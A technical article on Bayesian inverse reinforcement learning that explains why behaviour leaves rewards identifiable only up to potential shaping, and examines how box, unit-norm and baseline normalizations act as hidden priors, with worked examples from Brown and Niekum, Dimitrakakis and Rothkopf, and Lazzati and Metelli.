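# Reward normalization constraints as hidden priors in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

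## What Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, an observer watches an expert act and tries to recover the reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on optimal control and to economists of the 1970s who wanted to determine utility functions from observations. Stuart Russell posed it for machine learning in 1998. Engineers have since applied IRL to robots, self-driving cars and route-finding in Google Maps. *Q-based Variational Inverse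 Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these applications used versions that return a single best guess.

A single guess at the expert's reward is unreliable because many rewards explain the same behaviour. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir gave the example of a small world in which the expert's preferred action in one state leads at random to one of three states. The expert could be trying to reach any of the three. They proposed keeping all the candidate rewards and weighing them. Bayesian IRL starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that represents what the observer believes before seeing the expert's demonstrations. It combines this prior with the demonstrations to produce the reward posterior, the updated distribution over reward functions. The posterior's spread can help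 users act cautiously or decide which demonstration to ask for next.

How much of that posterior comes from the demonstrations and how much from the prior has an exact answer in the standard model.

### The model

The setting is a Markov decision process. It has S states, A actions, known probabilities for the next state s' given the current state s and action a, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Given a reward r(s,a), the optimal action value Q*(s,a) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

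Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[max_a' Q*(s',a')]

For γ below 1, this equation has exactly one solution Q* for each reward. Moving the last term to the other side also gives exactly one reward for each Q*. Computing the reward from Q* takes much less computation than solving for Q*, so Bajgar and colleagues infer Q* first and then convert it to a reward.

The observer knows everything about the process except the reward, and needs a rule that links reward to behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir supplied the one that is still standard, the Boltzmann likelihood:

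P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ_a' exp(β Q*(s,a'))

The inverse temperature β measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. If one action beats another by one unit of Q*, the odds in its favour are e^β to 1. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the expert approaches perfect play. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's policy does not change over time, so the probability of a whole set of demonstrations D is the product of these terms, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

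p(r | D) = p(D | r) p(r) / p(D)

The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel.

People do not really choose this way. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that human data differ observably from data simulated under such assumptions. They analyse the resulting errors separately from the reward's ambiguity, which would remain even if the model were exactly right.

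### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Take any reward r and any function c that assigns a number to each state, and form a new reward:

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) − γ E[c(s')]

This change is potential shaping. It adds c(s) to the reward in the current state s and subtracts a discounted c(s') for the next state s'. Along any infinite path, these terms cancel except for the value of c at the starting state, which the agent's choices cannot affect.

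We can check this by substituting Q*(s,a) + c(s) into the Bellman equation for r'. In the next state, c(s') is the same for every action, so the best value there is max_a' Q*(s',a') + c(s'). This adds γE[c(s')] to the right-hand side, which cancels the −γE[c(s')] in r' and leaves Q*(s,a) + c(s), so the equation holds. Because the equation has only one solution, Q*(s,a) + c(s) is the optimal action value for r'. In the Boltzmann likelihood, exp(βc(s)) then multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

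Potential shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves the Boltzmann expert's action probabilities the same in every state. The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is β times the difference between their Q*-values, so two rewards that predict the same probabilities must have Q*-values that differ only by some function of the state. Solving the Bellman equation for the reward turns that difference into the shaping formula. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove this for the Boltzmann expert and for an entropy-regularized one, which maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness. They let rewards depend on the next state as well, so reward can also be moved between possible next states without affecting behaviour, as long as its average stays the same. Economists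 had the result earlier for dynamic discrete choice, their version of the entropy-regularized model; *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces it to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar.

The rewards that shaping can produce from r form r's equivalence class, and they all give the observed behaviour the same probability. Cao and colleagues count the dimensions of such a class for the entropy-regularized agent, and the same count holds here. A reward consists of S×A numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so complete knowledge of the policy supplies only S×(A−1) independent values. That leaves S free dimensions, one c(s) for each state. In a gridworld with 100 states and four actions, perfect data would determine 300 of the reward's 400 dimensions and leave 100 free.

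For real data, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands the class of rewards that behaviour cannot distinguish to allow any change on state-action pairs that never occur. More demonstrations can cover those pairs, but they cannot shrink the class below S dimensions if they come from the same environment. Demonstrations from a second environment can, because a change to the reward then goes undetected only if it is shaping under both sets of transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different environments, or two suitable discount factors, determine the reward up to an added constant.

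The smallest useful example has one state and two actions, with rewards r1 and r2 and β = 1. The agent faces the same choice repeatedly, so the future is worth the same whichever action it takes now, and the two action values differ by d = r1 − r2. The agent takes action 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^−d). The reward pairs (2, 0), (1, −1) and (101, 99) all have d = 2, so under each of them the agent takes action 1 about 88% of the time. An observer can learn only d from behaviour. Each equivalence class, the set of reward pairs with the same d, is a diagonal line on the plane with axes r1 and r2.

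Multiplying the reward by a constant changes the predicted behaviour if β is fixed. With β = 1, the pair (1, 0) predicts action 1 about 73% of the time, and doubling it to (2, 0) raises that to 88%. The expert's error rate therefore gives information about scale, since a lower error rate implies a larger difference in value between the actions. If β is unknown, the data cannot determine the scale, because the likelihood depends only on the product of β and Q*. For example, (1, 0) with β = 2 fits any data exactly as well as (2, 0) with β = 1. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) fixes the scale by setting the temperature to one and interpreting all rewards in the resulting units.

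If the observer assumes a perfectly optimal expert, behaviour reveals only which actions are best. This also leaves the scale of the reward undetermined, and every reward with the same best actions in every state falls into one class. In the two-action example, the class for an expert who always takes action 1 is the whole half-plane where r1 exceeds r2, rather than a line. If ties count as optimal, even a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

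Some of the literature uses a looser notion of equivalence that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) observe that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant don't change the ordering of policies, so it is safe for most applications to treat the resulting rewards as equivalent. This works for choosing a policy, but for inference with a Boltzmann likelihood at fixed β, it groups together rewards that the data can distinguish.

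Rewards that depend only on the state, which Ramachandran and Amir use to avoid overfitting, have smaller equivalence classes. The shaped reward must also not depend on the action, so E[c(s')] must be the same for every action available in a state. If the actions lead to sufficiently varied next states, only a constant c satisfies this condition. Other choices of c are possible if, for example, the states fall into two groups and the process always alternates between them. Adding any amount x to the rewards in one group and subtracting x/γ from those in the other then changes no decision.

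A constant c = k always passes. It adds (1−γ)k to every reward, which doesn't change behaviour if the process never ends. When episodes do end, Skalse et al. and Jenner and Gleave both require c to be zero in terminal states. This rules out the constant shift, because a bonus on every step would give the agent an incentive to prolong the episode.

### What the demonstrations leave to the prior

Describe each reward by two coordinates: φ, which identifies its equivalence class, and λ, which gives its position within the class. In the two-action example φ is d, and λ can be the average m = (r1 + r2)/2. The likelihood depends on φ alone, so Bayes' rule becomes

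p(φ, λ | D) ∝ p(D | φ) p(φ) p(λ | φ)

and the posterior splits into two factors:

p(φ, λ | D) = p(φ | D) × p(λ | φ)

The first factor is a posterior over classes, and it sharpens as demonstrations accumulate. The second is the prior within each class, which no number of demonstrations changes.

*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) describes this factorization for statistical models in general and illustrates it with an HIV survey. Of 787 people, 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive, and 36 had no recorded result. An analyst who assumes nothing about the missing results might put a uniform prior on the share of positives among them. The posterior for that share is then also uniform, whatever the data. A larger survey would measure the fraction of missing results more precisely but would provide no information about what those results were.

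Suppose r1 and r2 have independent standard normal priors, and the expert takes action 1 in 900 of 1,000 trials. The data put the difference d = r1 − r2 close to 2.2. The posterior means are about 1.1 for r1 and −1.1 for r2, each with a standard deviation of about 0.71. Nearly all of that spread comes from the average m = (r1 + r2)/2, whose posterior is identical to its prior, so a million more trials would leave the standard deviation at 0.71. The prior also entirely determines the midpoint of the two posterior means, which is zero.

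A prior on rewards therefore affects the posterior in two ways. It fixes p(λ | φ), which data cannot change. It also sets p(φ), the induced prior on the quantities that behaviour can reveal. Enough data can override the induced prior, but with few demonstrations it can matter a lot. A prior that looks neutral in r1 and r2 may not look neutral in d.

Gustafson warns that in many models the possible values of λ depend on φ, so learning φ indirectly shifts beliefs about λ. A hard limit on rewards tends to have this effect because it cuts each equivalence class down to a slice, and the slices of different classes can differ in length and position. The overall distribution of m may then change as data arrive, even though its distribution within each class stays the same.

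One option is to place no prior within equivalence classes. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts the prior on the choice probabilities, which the data do identify, and converts their posterior into a posterior for the set of parameters consistent with them. In IRL, the analogous output would be a distribution over equivalence classes. A user who wants one reward function, or error bars on the reward of a particular state, still has to add an assumption.

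A flat prior over all real numbers does not give a proper posterior here, meaning one whose total probability is finite. Ramachandran and Amir suggest this prior, in passing, for users who do not want to name a largest possible reward. Its total probability is infinite, which statisticians often accept because the likelihood usually makes the posterior total finite. For example, a flat prior on the mean of a normal distribution with known variance gives a proper posterior after one observation. But here the likelihood is constant along each class, so the total is the integral of p(D | φ) over classes multiplied by the size of a class, which is infinite. In the two-action example, the diagonal lines are infinitely long, and (1,000,002, 1,000,000) is exactly as plausible as (2, 0). Restricting rewards to states does not solve the problem, because the constant shift survives in any process that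 never ends. A proper posterior needs a prior that either stops somewhere along the class or falls off fast enough, as the normal prior does.

### From the posterior to a policy

To act, a user must pick one policy without knowing which reward is correct. Ramachandran and Amir measure the loss of a policy π under a reward r by the gap, in each state, between the optimal value and the value π achieves. Their Theorem 3 states that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward minimizes the expected loss.

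The proof rests on linearity. For a fixed policy π and rewards on states, the vector of values is

V^π = (I − γT^π)^−1 r

where T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. This is a fixed matrix times the reward, so the average value of π over the posterior equals its value under the average reward. The optimal values do not depend on π. Minimizing the expected loss therefore means maximizing the value under the mean reward, and the policy that is optimal for the mean reward does this in every state at once.

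Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every way of combining the losses across states (every p-norm), but their argument proves it only for the sum, which is what most people would use anyway. The theorem can fail for the largest loss. Suppose the choices in two states do not affect each other, and two candidate rewards have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. In the first state, action b is better than a by 1 under the 0.4 candidate, and a is better than b by 1 under the other. In the second state, x is better than y by 2 under the 0.4 candidate, and y is better than x by 1 under the other. The mean reward favours a and x, but that policy loses 1 in one of the two states whichever candidate is right, so its largest loss is always 1. The policy of b and x loses nothing under the 0.4 candidate and has a largest loss of 1 under the other, for an average of 0.6, so someone who cares about the worst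 state should prefer it.

Shaping is also linear, so the average of many shaping terms is the shaping term for the average c. If the observer changes the prior within equivalence classes but not the distribution over classes, the posterior mean reward changes only by a shaping term (provided the mean exists), and its optimal policy stays the same. Together with the theorem, this means that the induced prior over classes can affect the recommended behaviour, but the prior within classes cannot, as long as the policy will run in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

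A shaping term that leaves the best action unchanged in one environment can change it in another, because the term contains the first environment's transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues stress this case because a main reason to infer agents' rewards is to predict what they will do in other settings. Skalse and Abate make a related distinction between imitation, where the inferred reward only has to help produce good behaviour, and attempts to understand what an agent wants, where the reward itself has to be correct.

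Demonstrations from one environment cannot pick a point within a class, so anyone who needs a single reward must add a restriction. Van der Laan and colleagues call it a normalization, and note that domain knowledge may guide the choice. Practitioners mostly use one of three:

- A box constraint keeps every reward between −Rmax and Rmax, usually with a uniform prior inside.
- A unit-norm constraint applies to rewards that are weighted sums of features, and requires the weights to have norm 1, measured either by the sum of their absolute values (L1) or by Euclidean length (L2).
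- A baseline constraint sets the reward of a chosen action, state, trajectory or terminal state to a known value, usually zero.

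## The view that normalization only fixes the units

The simplest view of these constraints is that they only choose a unit of measurement. An agent that maximizes reward behaves the same way if every reward doubles, so fixing the size of the reward seems to lose nothing. Ramachandran and Amir remarked in 2007 that scaling rewards down to fit a range is not a real restriction. The strongest argument for this view comes from a problem that has no answer until someone fixes the scale.

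### Bounding the loss of a policy

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that learns to lift patients out of bed by watching an expert. Before anyone relies on the robot, its developers want an upper bound on how much worse its policy is than the best policy under the expert's reward. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

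The reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The value of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected discounted count of each feature. If π* is the optimal policy under R, the loss of π is

V*_R − V^π_R = w·(μ(π*) − μ(π))

Multiplying the weight vector w by 10 doesn't change the optimal policy but multiplies the loss by 10, so rescaling w can give a suboptimal policy any positive loss. Brown and Niekum therefore set the L1 norm of w to 1. They write that this "only eliminates the trivial all-zero reward function", since any other weight vector can be divided by its norm.

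This view is correct about optimal policies. The constraint even allows constant rewards, under which every policy is optimal. It also allows infinitely many rewards that share an optimal policy but assign different losses to π, as Brown and Niekum point out. Fixing the scale is therefore not enough to determine the bound.

With the norm fixed, the largest possible loss is at least finite. If the expert is optimal, it equals the largest gap between the expert and π in the count of any single feature, because the worst reward puts all its weight there. The demonstrations may make that reward very unlikely. Brown and Niekum prefer to bound the α-value-at-risk, the level that the loss stays below with posterior probability α. They compute it in three steps:

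1. Draw N weight vectors of norm 1 from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, a program that visits each region of reward space in proportion to its posterior probability.
2. For each sampled reward, find the optimal policy and compute the loss of π.
3. Sort the losses and report the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1−α)) − ½⌉ and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

In their gridworld runs, the sampler took 10,000 steps. They dropped the first 100 and kept every 20th of the rest, which left 495 rewards. For α = 0.95 the formula gives k = 478, seven places above the simple estimate of the 95th percentile. This margin accounts for the limited number of samples but not for a bad prior, because the 95% confidence refers to a quantile of the posterior, whatever prior went into it.

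### How well the bound works

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9×9 gridworlds with no terminal states. Each cell had one of eight features, moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and γ was 0.9. In one comparison, they took π from an existing IRL algorithm and compared their bound with an earlier one by Syed and Schapire, which does not consider which rewards are likely. The table gives the average amount by which each bound exceeded the true loss, and how often each bound was valid.

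| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 value-at-risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 0.99 value-at-risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to get as close as the 0.95 bound got with one. Under the normalization, with one feature per cell and an L1 norm of 1, the rewards of two cells differ by at most 1. No policy can therefore lose more than 10 at γ = 0.9, so the older bound's value of more than 47 is too weak to rule out any possible loss.

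The second test used a driving simulator and a single demonstration of 100 steps, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road. Brown and Niekum ranked three policies. One kept to the right lane and had no collisions, one ignored other cars and averaged 13.65 collisions, and one tried to hit them and averaged 42.75. The 0.95 value-at-risk bounds were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which ranked the policies correctly. The worst-case feature bounds were 5.51, 1.93 and 4.11, which ranked the only safe policy last. That policy's lane use differed most from the demonstration, and collisions were too rare to outweigh this difference.

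These are good results for the method, but they are weak evidence that the prior is harmless. In the gridworlds, Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random from the same norm-1 set that their uniform prior covered. When the true weights are drawn from the prior and the likelihood is correct, a Bayesian bound holds at its stated rate on average, so this test had little chance of exposing a bad prior. The driving test avoids this problem, but it involves only three policies, which differ enormously. Brown and Niekum leave the effects of other priors to future work. Brown's dissertation, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), repeated the argument for the L1 norm and kept the uniform prior as the default. It also introduced Bayesian REX, a faster method that learns from ranked demonstrations.

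### Separating the reward from the noise

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) normalizes for a different reason, which is to infer the inverse temperature β (written c in the paper) together with the reward. An earlier paper, *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011), had given each reward an independent Beta prior between 0 and 1, and β a Gamma prior. That left the scale undetermined, since halving every reward and doubling β changes no prediction.

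Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's new choice is a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Halving every number in such a list would violate the sum constraint. They credit the prior with "clearly separating" the reward from β and with bringing the Bayesian approach closer to methods that bound the L1 norm, which for non-negative rewards is the sum.

In the two-action example, under a flat Dirichlet prior, r1 is uniform on [0, 1] and r2 = 1 − r1. The difference d = r1 − r2 equals 2r1 − 1, so it is uniform on [−1, 1]. For each d in that range, the line r1 − r2 = d crosses r1 + r2 = 1 at one point, so the prior allows only one reward with that difference. This removes the spread among rewards with the same d, which data could never reduce.

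If β were fixed at 1, this prior would cap the probability of the better action at 73%, but β has its own prior, so there is no such cap. Fitting an expert who takes action 1 in 900 of 1,000 trials requires βd to be about 2.2, which is possible with β = 2.2 and d = 1.

But so does β = 4.4 with d = 0.5, so the separation is incomplete. Mixing any reward with a constant reward shrinks all its differences by the same factor and keeps the sum at 1, and a larger β compensates. This works whenever adding a constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged, as in a process that never ends. Suppose β has the earlier paper's Gamma(1,1) prior, which is exponential with mean 1. Once the data have fixed βd at 2.2, the posterior mean of d is about 0.78, and further trials will not change it. If the exponential prior has mean 10 instead, the posterior mean is about 0.48. Both posteriors give the same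 predicted choices and lead to the same recommended action, so a user who needs only those can ignore the difference. But if a user interprets d as the strength of the expert's preference, the estimate mostly reflects the prior on β.

The experiments in the two papers do not isolate the effect of normalization. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf mainly tested whether sharing information across tasks helps, and in their random decision processes they drew the true rewards from Dirichlet distributions. In the earlier paper they blamed the poor results of Ramachandran and Amir's method on its "very restrictive prior", but there too the true rewards came from their own family of Beta priors. They also reported that the older method depended most on its starting point, which could also explain the poor results.

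Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf find the Boltzmann likelihood hard to justify, so they also offer a model without it. This model puts a prior on ε, a limit on how much value the expert's policy gives up in any state. Like Brown and Niekum's bound, it needs a fixed reward scale, because if rewards could shrink freely, every policy would fall within any ε.

### When the convention is harmless

The view that normalization only fixes the units is correct when the user stays in one environment, the scale of the reward is free or inferred separately, and the question is how policies rank under a single reward.

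Skalse and Abate prove that if two rewards produce the same behaviour from a Boltzmann expert in a given environment, they also rank all policies there in the same order. With enough data from such an expert, an IRL algorithm therefore finds a reward that ranks policies correctly, whichever of the equivalent rewards it returns. They call the remaining ambiguity "unproblematic", provided that the environment stays the same and the model of the expert is right. The second condition is demanding, since Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward, which no choice of units can correct.

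The first condition fails whenever someone infers a reward in a simulator and uses it in the real world. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) studies this case. Shaping can change the best action in a new environment, so the agent's behavior there can depend on which reward in the class the normalization keeps. The later findings on fixed terminal and baseline rewards test this condition, because those constraints choose a reward from the class directly.

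*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL and imitation learning in transport research, allows rescaling only if the scale of the noise changes to match. If β stays at 1, normalizing can produce different predictions for rewards from the same class. Dividing the pairs (2, 0) and (101, 99) by their L1 norms gives (1, 0) and (0.505, 0.495), and the predicted probability of action 1 falls from 88% for both pairs to about 73% for the first and 50% for the second. To restore the original prediction, β would have to be 2 for the first pair and 200 for the second.

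Brown and Niekum justify fixing the L1 norm at 1 by the fact that scaling the reward never changes the optimal policy, but scaling does change their likelihood, which is Boltzmann with a fixed β. Once the norm is 1, β alone has to represent how large the expert's preferences are compared with the noise, and they chose β by hand. When the simulated expert acted at random 20% of the time, values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that were highly accurate and tighter than the worst-case bound. At β = 50, the bounds often fell below the true loss. The sections on bounded ranges and unit-norm weights examine how fixing β affects the posterior.

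Normalization can be a convention when someone compares two known rewards. Skalse and Abate define STARC metrics, a family of distances that remove shaping from each reward and then divide by a norm. A small distance guarantees that optimizing one reward instead of the other loses little value, and a large distance guarantees that it can lose a lot. Using a different norm changes these distances by at most a constant factor.

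A posterior contains many rewards, though, and averaging over them requires a common scale. Suppose two rewards are equally probable. Reward A puts all its weight on feature 1, and reward B weights features 1 and 2 equally. Policy X collects 2.6 more of feature 2, and policy Y collects 1 more of feature 1. If the L1 norm is 1, the weights are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). X then loses 1 relative to Y under A, and Y loses 0.8 relative to X under B, so Y has the lower average and worst-case loss. If the L2 norm is 1 instead, B becomes (0.71, 0.71) and Y's loss under B rises to 1.13, so X has the lower average and worst-case loss.

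The ranking of X and Y under each reward stayed the same. Switching norms changed how much B counts relative to A, whereas a change of units would have multiplied both losses by the same number and left their relative weight unchanged. Posterior means and value-at-risk bounds both combine rewards in this way, so they fall outside the third condition. The section on unit-norm weights tests how much this matters, and the search for priors that favour no policy addresses the related question of how much probability each policy receives.

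Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove the units from the loss itself. They call a threshold in raw reward units "uninterpretable" and divide the loss by the gap in value between the optimal policy and a uniformly random one. A result of 0.1 means that the policy gives up 10% of the possible improvement over random behaviour. Multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't change this ratio, and neither does shaping, which shifts the value of every policy equally. They still set the L2 norm of the weights to 1 when they compute the posterior. Their common scale for different rewards is also a choice, because a baseline other than the random policy would change how much each reward counts.

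## The view that a normalization should favour no policy

Each reward implies some behaviour, so a prior over rewards is also a prior over what the expert will do. This is true even of a uniform prior over a range of rewards, which seems a natural way to express ignorance. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, offers it to users who know only the reward's range. Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior over rewards can make some policies more probable than others before the observer has seen any demonstrations. They consider this a hidden bias and propose a different bounded set of rewards to remove it.

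Lazzati and Metelli want to act well in a new environment, which may have different transition probabilities, a different discount factor or a limit on costs. Some methods pick an arbitrary reward that explains the expert's behaviour, which is optimistic. Others guard against the worst such reward, which can be too cautious and requires a bounded set, since otherwise every policy's worst-case loss can be infinite. Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average the loss over all these rewards. The policy with the lowest average loss is then the one that is optimal for the average reward, by the same linearity argument that Ramachandran and Amir used, and this remains true in a new environment with cost limits. They still have to choose which bounded set to average over.

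### How the cube treats policies unequally

The usual set of rewards is the cube [−1, 1]^(SA), where each of the S×A rewards lies between −1 and 1. If the expert always acts optimally, the prior probability of a deterministic policy is the share of the cube's volume in which that policy is optimal. Lazzati and Metelli use a two-state world to prove that these shares can differ (their Proposition 3.1). In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2. In state 2, both actions keep it there. There are four deterministic policies, so a neutral prior would give each a probability of 1/4.

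As γ approaches 1, the one-time reward for moving becomes negligible, so staying in state 1 is optimal only if its reward is higher than both of the rewards available in state 2. Under the uniform prior, these three rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, so staying is optimal with probability 1/3. The two policies that stay have probability 1/6 each, and the two that move have probability 1/3 each. Lazzati and Metelli get the 1/6 by integrating to find the region's volume, 8/3, and dividing it by the volume of the whole cube, 16.

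The imbalance can be larger when rewards depend only on the state. In another of their examples, the agent can stay or switch in each of two states. Always switching and always staying are each optimal only if the two states have exactly equal rewards, which has probability zero. The other two policies, which each settle in a different state, get probability 1/2 each.

The rewards that explain a Boltzmann expert's action probabilities form an equivalence class with fewer dimensions than the cube. Proposition 3.2 compares how much of each class lies inside the cube, using the two-action example with β = 1. If an expert takes action 1 with probability p, the reward difference d = r1 − r2 must equal log(p/(1−p)). Within the square [−1, 1]², r2 can then range over an interval of length 2 − |d|, which is 2 for p = 1/2 but only about 1.31 for p = 1/3. The square therefore gives more weight to a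 nearly indifferent expert than to one with a clear preference, and it excludes any preference with |d| > 2.

Which policies benefit depends on the environment. Lazzati and Metelli also consider an observer who is unsure of the transition probabilities and puts a uniform prior on them. The cube then gives every deterministic policy the same average volume across environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns one environment into another that is equally likely. Averaging does not remove the differences between stochastic policies. In the two-action example, every action leads back to the same state, so only one transition model is possible, and the slices still differ in length.

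### Bounding values instead of rewards

The replacement starts from a different way of writing the reward. Let V(s) be the optimal value of state s, and let Adv(s,a) be the advantage of action a, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The Bellman equation gives

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s')] + Adv(s,a)

The V terms are a shaping term, so V gives the reward's position within its equivalence class, and Adv identifies the class. Lazzati and Metelli put limits on V and Adv instead of on r. For an optimal expert with policy π, the limits are

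|V(s)| ≤ C1 k_π and |Adv(s,a)| ≤ C2, where k_π = |det(I − γT^π)|^(−1/S)

Here C1 and C2 are constants that the user chooses, and T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. The factor k_π is there to make the volumes equal, as follows:

1. For a given π, each of the S values can vary over a length of 2·C1·k_π, and each of the S(A−1) advantages of the other actions over a length of C2. Together they fill a box of volume (2·C1·k_π)^S × C2^(S(A−1)).
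2. Converting values and advantages into rewards is a linear map, which multiplies volume by |det(I − γT^π)|. This equals k_π^(−S).
3. The factors of k_π cancel. What remains is (2·C1)^S × C2^(S(A−1)), which is the same for every deterministic policy.

In the stay-or-move world, the determinant is (1−γ)² for a policy that stays and 1−γ for one that moves. Without the correction, the policies that move would have ten times as much volume as those that stay at γ = 0.9.

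For a Boltzmann expert, and for the entropy-regularized one, Lazzati and Metelli use the simpler limits |V(s)| ≤ C1 and |Adv(s,a)| ≤ C2. The action probabilities fix the advantages exactly. With β = 1, the Boltzmann expert's advantages are

Adv(s,a) = log( π(a|s) / max_a' π(a'|s) )

Only V can vary, and it has the same range for every policy. The slices for different policies are therefore shifted copies of one shape and have equal volume. In the two-action example, the limit on V keeps the larger reward between −(1−γ)C1 and (1−γ)C1, and the smaller reward lies d below it, so the allowed segment of every diagonal line has the same length.

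C2 has to be large enough to include the policies of interest. If the expert takes no action with probability below π_min, then C2 = log(1/π_min) is always enough. (The condition in the paper is slightly too weak. For an expert who takes two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it allows C2 = 1.61, but the rarer action has an advantage of −2.20.)

The new sets can be much wider than the cube, although Lazzati and Metelli describe them as close to it in size. Their guarantee that the Boltzmann set contains the cube requires C1 and C2 to be at least 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. Rewards in the set can then be as high as 19.

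### The average rewards

The average reward over each set has a closed form, so no sampler is necessary. Up to rescaling and adding a constant, Lazzati and Metelli obtain:

- For an optimal expert, the reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others. In states that the expert never visits, every action gets 1/A.
- For an entropy-regularized expert, it is log π(a|s).
- For a Boltzmann expert, it is log( π(a|s) / max_a' π(a'|s) ).

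The last two assume that the expert visits every state. All three hold because the range for V is symmetric around zero, so V averages to zero, the shaping term disappears, and only the average advantage is left. For an optimal expert, each action not taken has an average advantage of −C2/2, which becomes the 0 on the rescaled version.

In the two-action example with d > 0, the Boltzmann form gives the rewards (0, −d). The cube gives (d/2, −d/2), because r2 varies between −1 and 1 − d and its midpoint is −d/2. Both pairs have the same difference, so they account equally well for the expert's choices, but they imply different values for the state itself. The Boltzmann form sets the reward of the expert's favourite action to zero in every state, much as economists set the reward of a chosen "anchor" action to zero, except that here the anchor depends on the data.

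This disagreement can change behaviour in a new environment. Suppose an expert acts in two unconnected rooms, taking the better action 62% of the time in room X (d = 0.5) and 82% of the time in room Y (d = 1.5). In the new environment, the agent chooses one room to stay in. The cube's average reward for the better action is 0.25 in X and 0.75 in Y, so the agent should choose Y. Under the Boltzmann form, the better action earns zero in both rooms, so the agent is indifferent. The demonstrations give no evidence about which room is better. Using the cube in effect means assuming that a room where the expert has stronger preferences is better, while using the policy-neutral set means assuming that the two rooms are equally good.

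The same property means that, if the expert has visited every state and there are no cost limits, the optimal policy for the Boltzmann form after transfer is to take the expert's favourite action in every state, whatever the new transition probabilities and discount factor are. The favourite action always earns the highest available reward, so no plan can beat taking it every time. Lazzati and Metelli prove this in their Proposition E.1, and the same holds for the optimal-expert form. For example, if an expert walks right along a corridor to an exit and the new environment reverses the controls, this policy still presses "right" in every cell and moves away from the exit. Whether that is correct depends on whether the expert wanted to leave or liked pressing "right".

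The entropy-regularized form does not always copy in this way, because log π(a|s) for the most probable action differs between states. This form has been in use for longer. Lazzati and Metelli note that Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine considered it in 2017 as a reward for imitation, found that it could fail in new environments, and so made further assumptions about the reward.

### What happened in the gridworlds

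Lazzati and Metelli illustrated the method in a 10×10 gridworld in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. The new environment reversed the four directions, so "left" moved the agent right. They assumed the observer knew the expert's policy exactly in the cells the expert visited. One expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped, and another chose its actions at random with fixed probabilities.

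The resulting policies mostly aimed to repeat the expert's actions in the cells where the expert had taken them. They closely resembled a policy that Lazzati and Metelli built for comparison, which matches the expert's original frequencies of states and actions as closely as the new environment allows. The main difference was that the comparison policy gave the most weight to the cells the expert had visited most often, whereas the new method treated all visited cells alike. When some cells were off limits and γ was 0.9, the comparison policy went around the obstacle to reach distant visited cells, while the entropy-regularized version went to closer ones. At γ = 0.99, the entropy-regularized version also went around the obstacle.

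Two simpler methods looked worse on visual inspection. The first copied the expert's action probabilities and acted at random elsewhere. It produced what the paper calls "quite meaningless behaviors", and it can break cost limits. The second planned with an arbitrary reward that explained the expert's policy, and its behaviour had little relation to the expert's.

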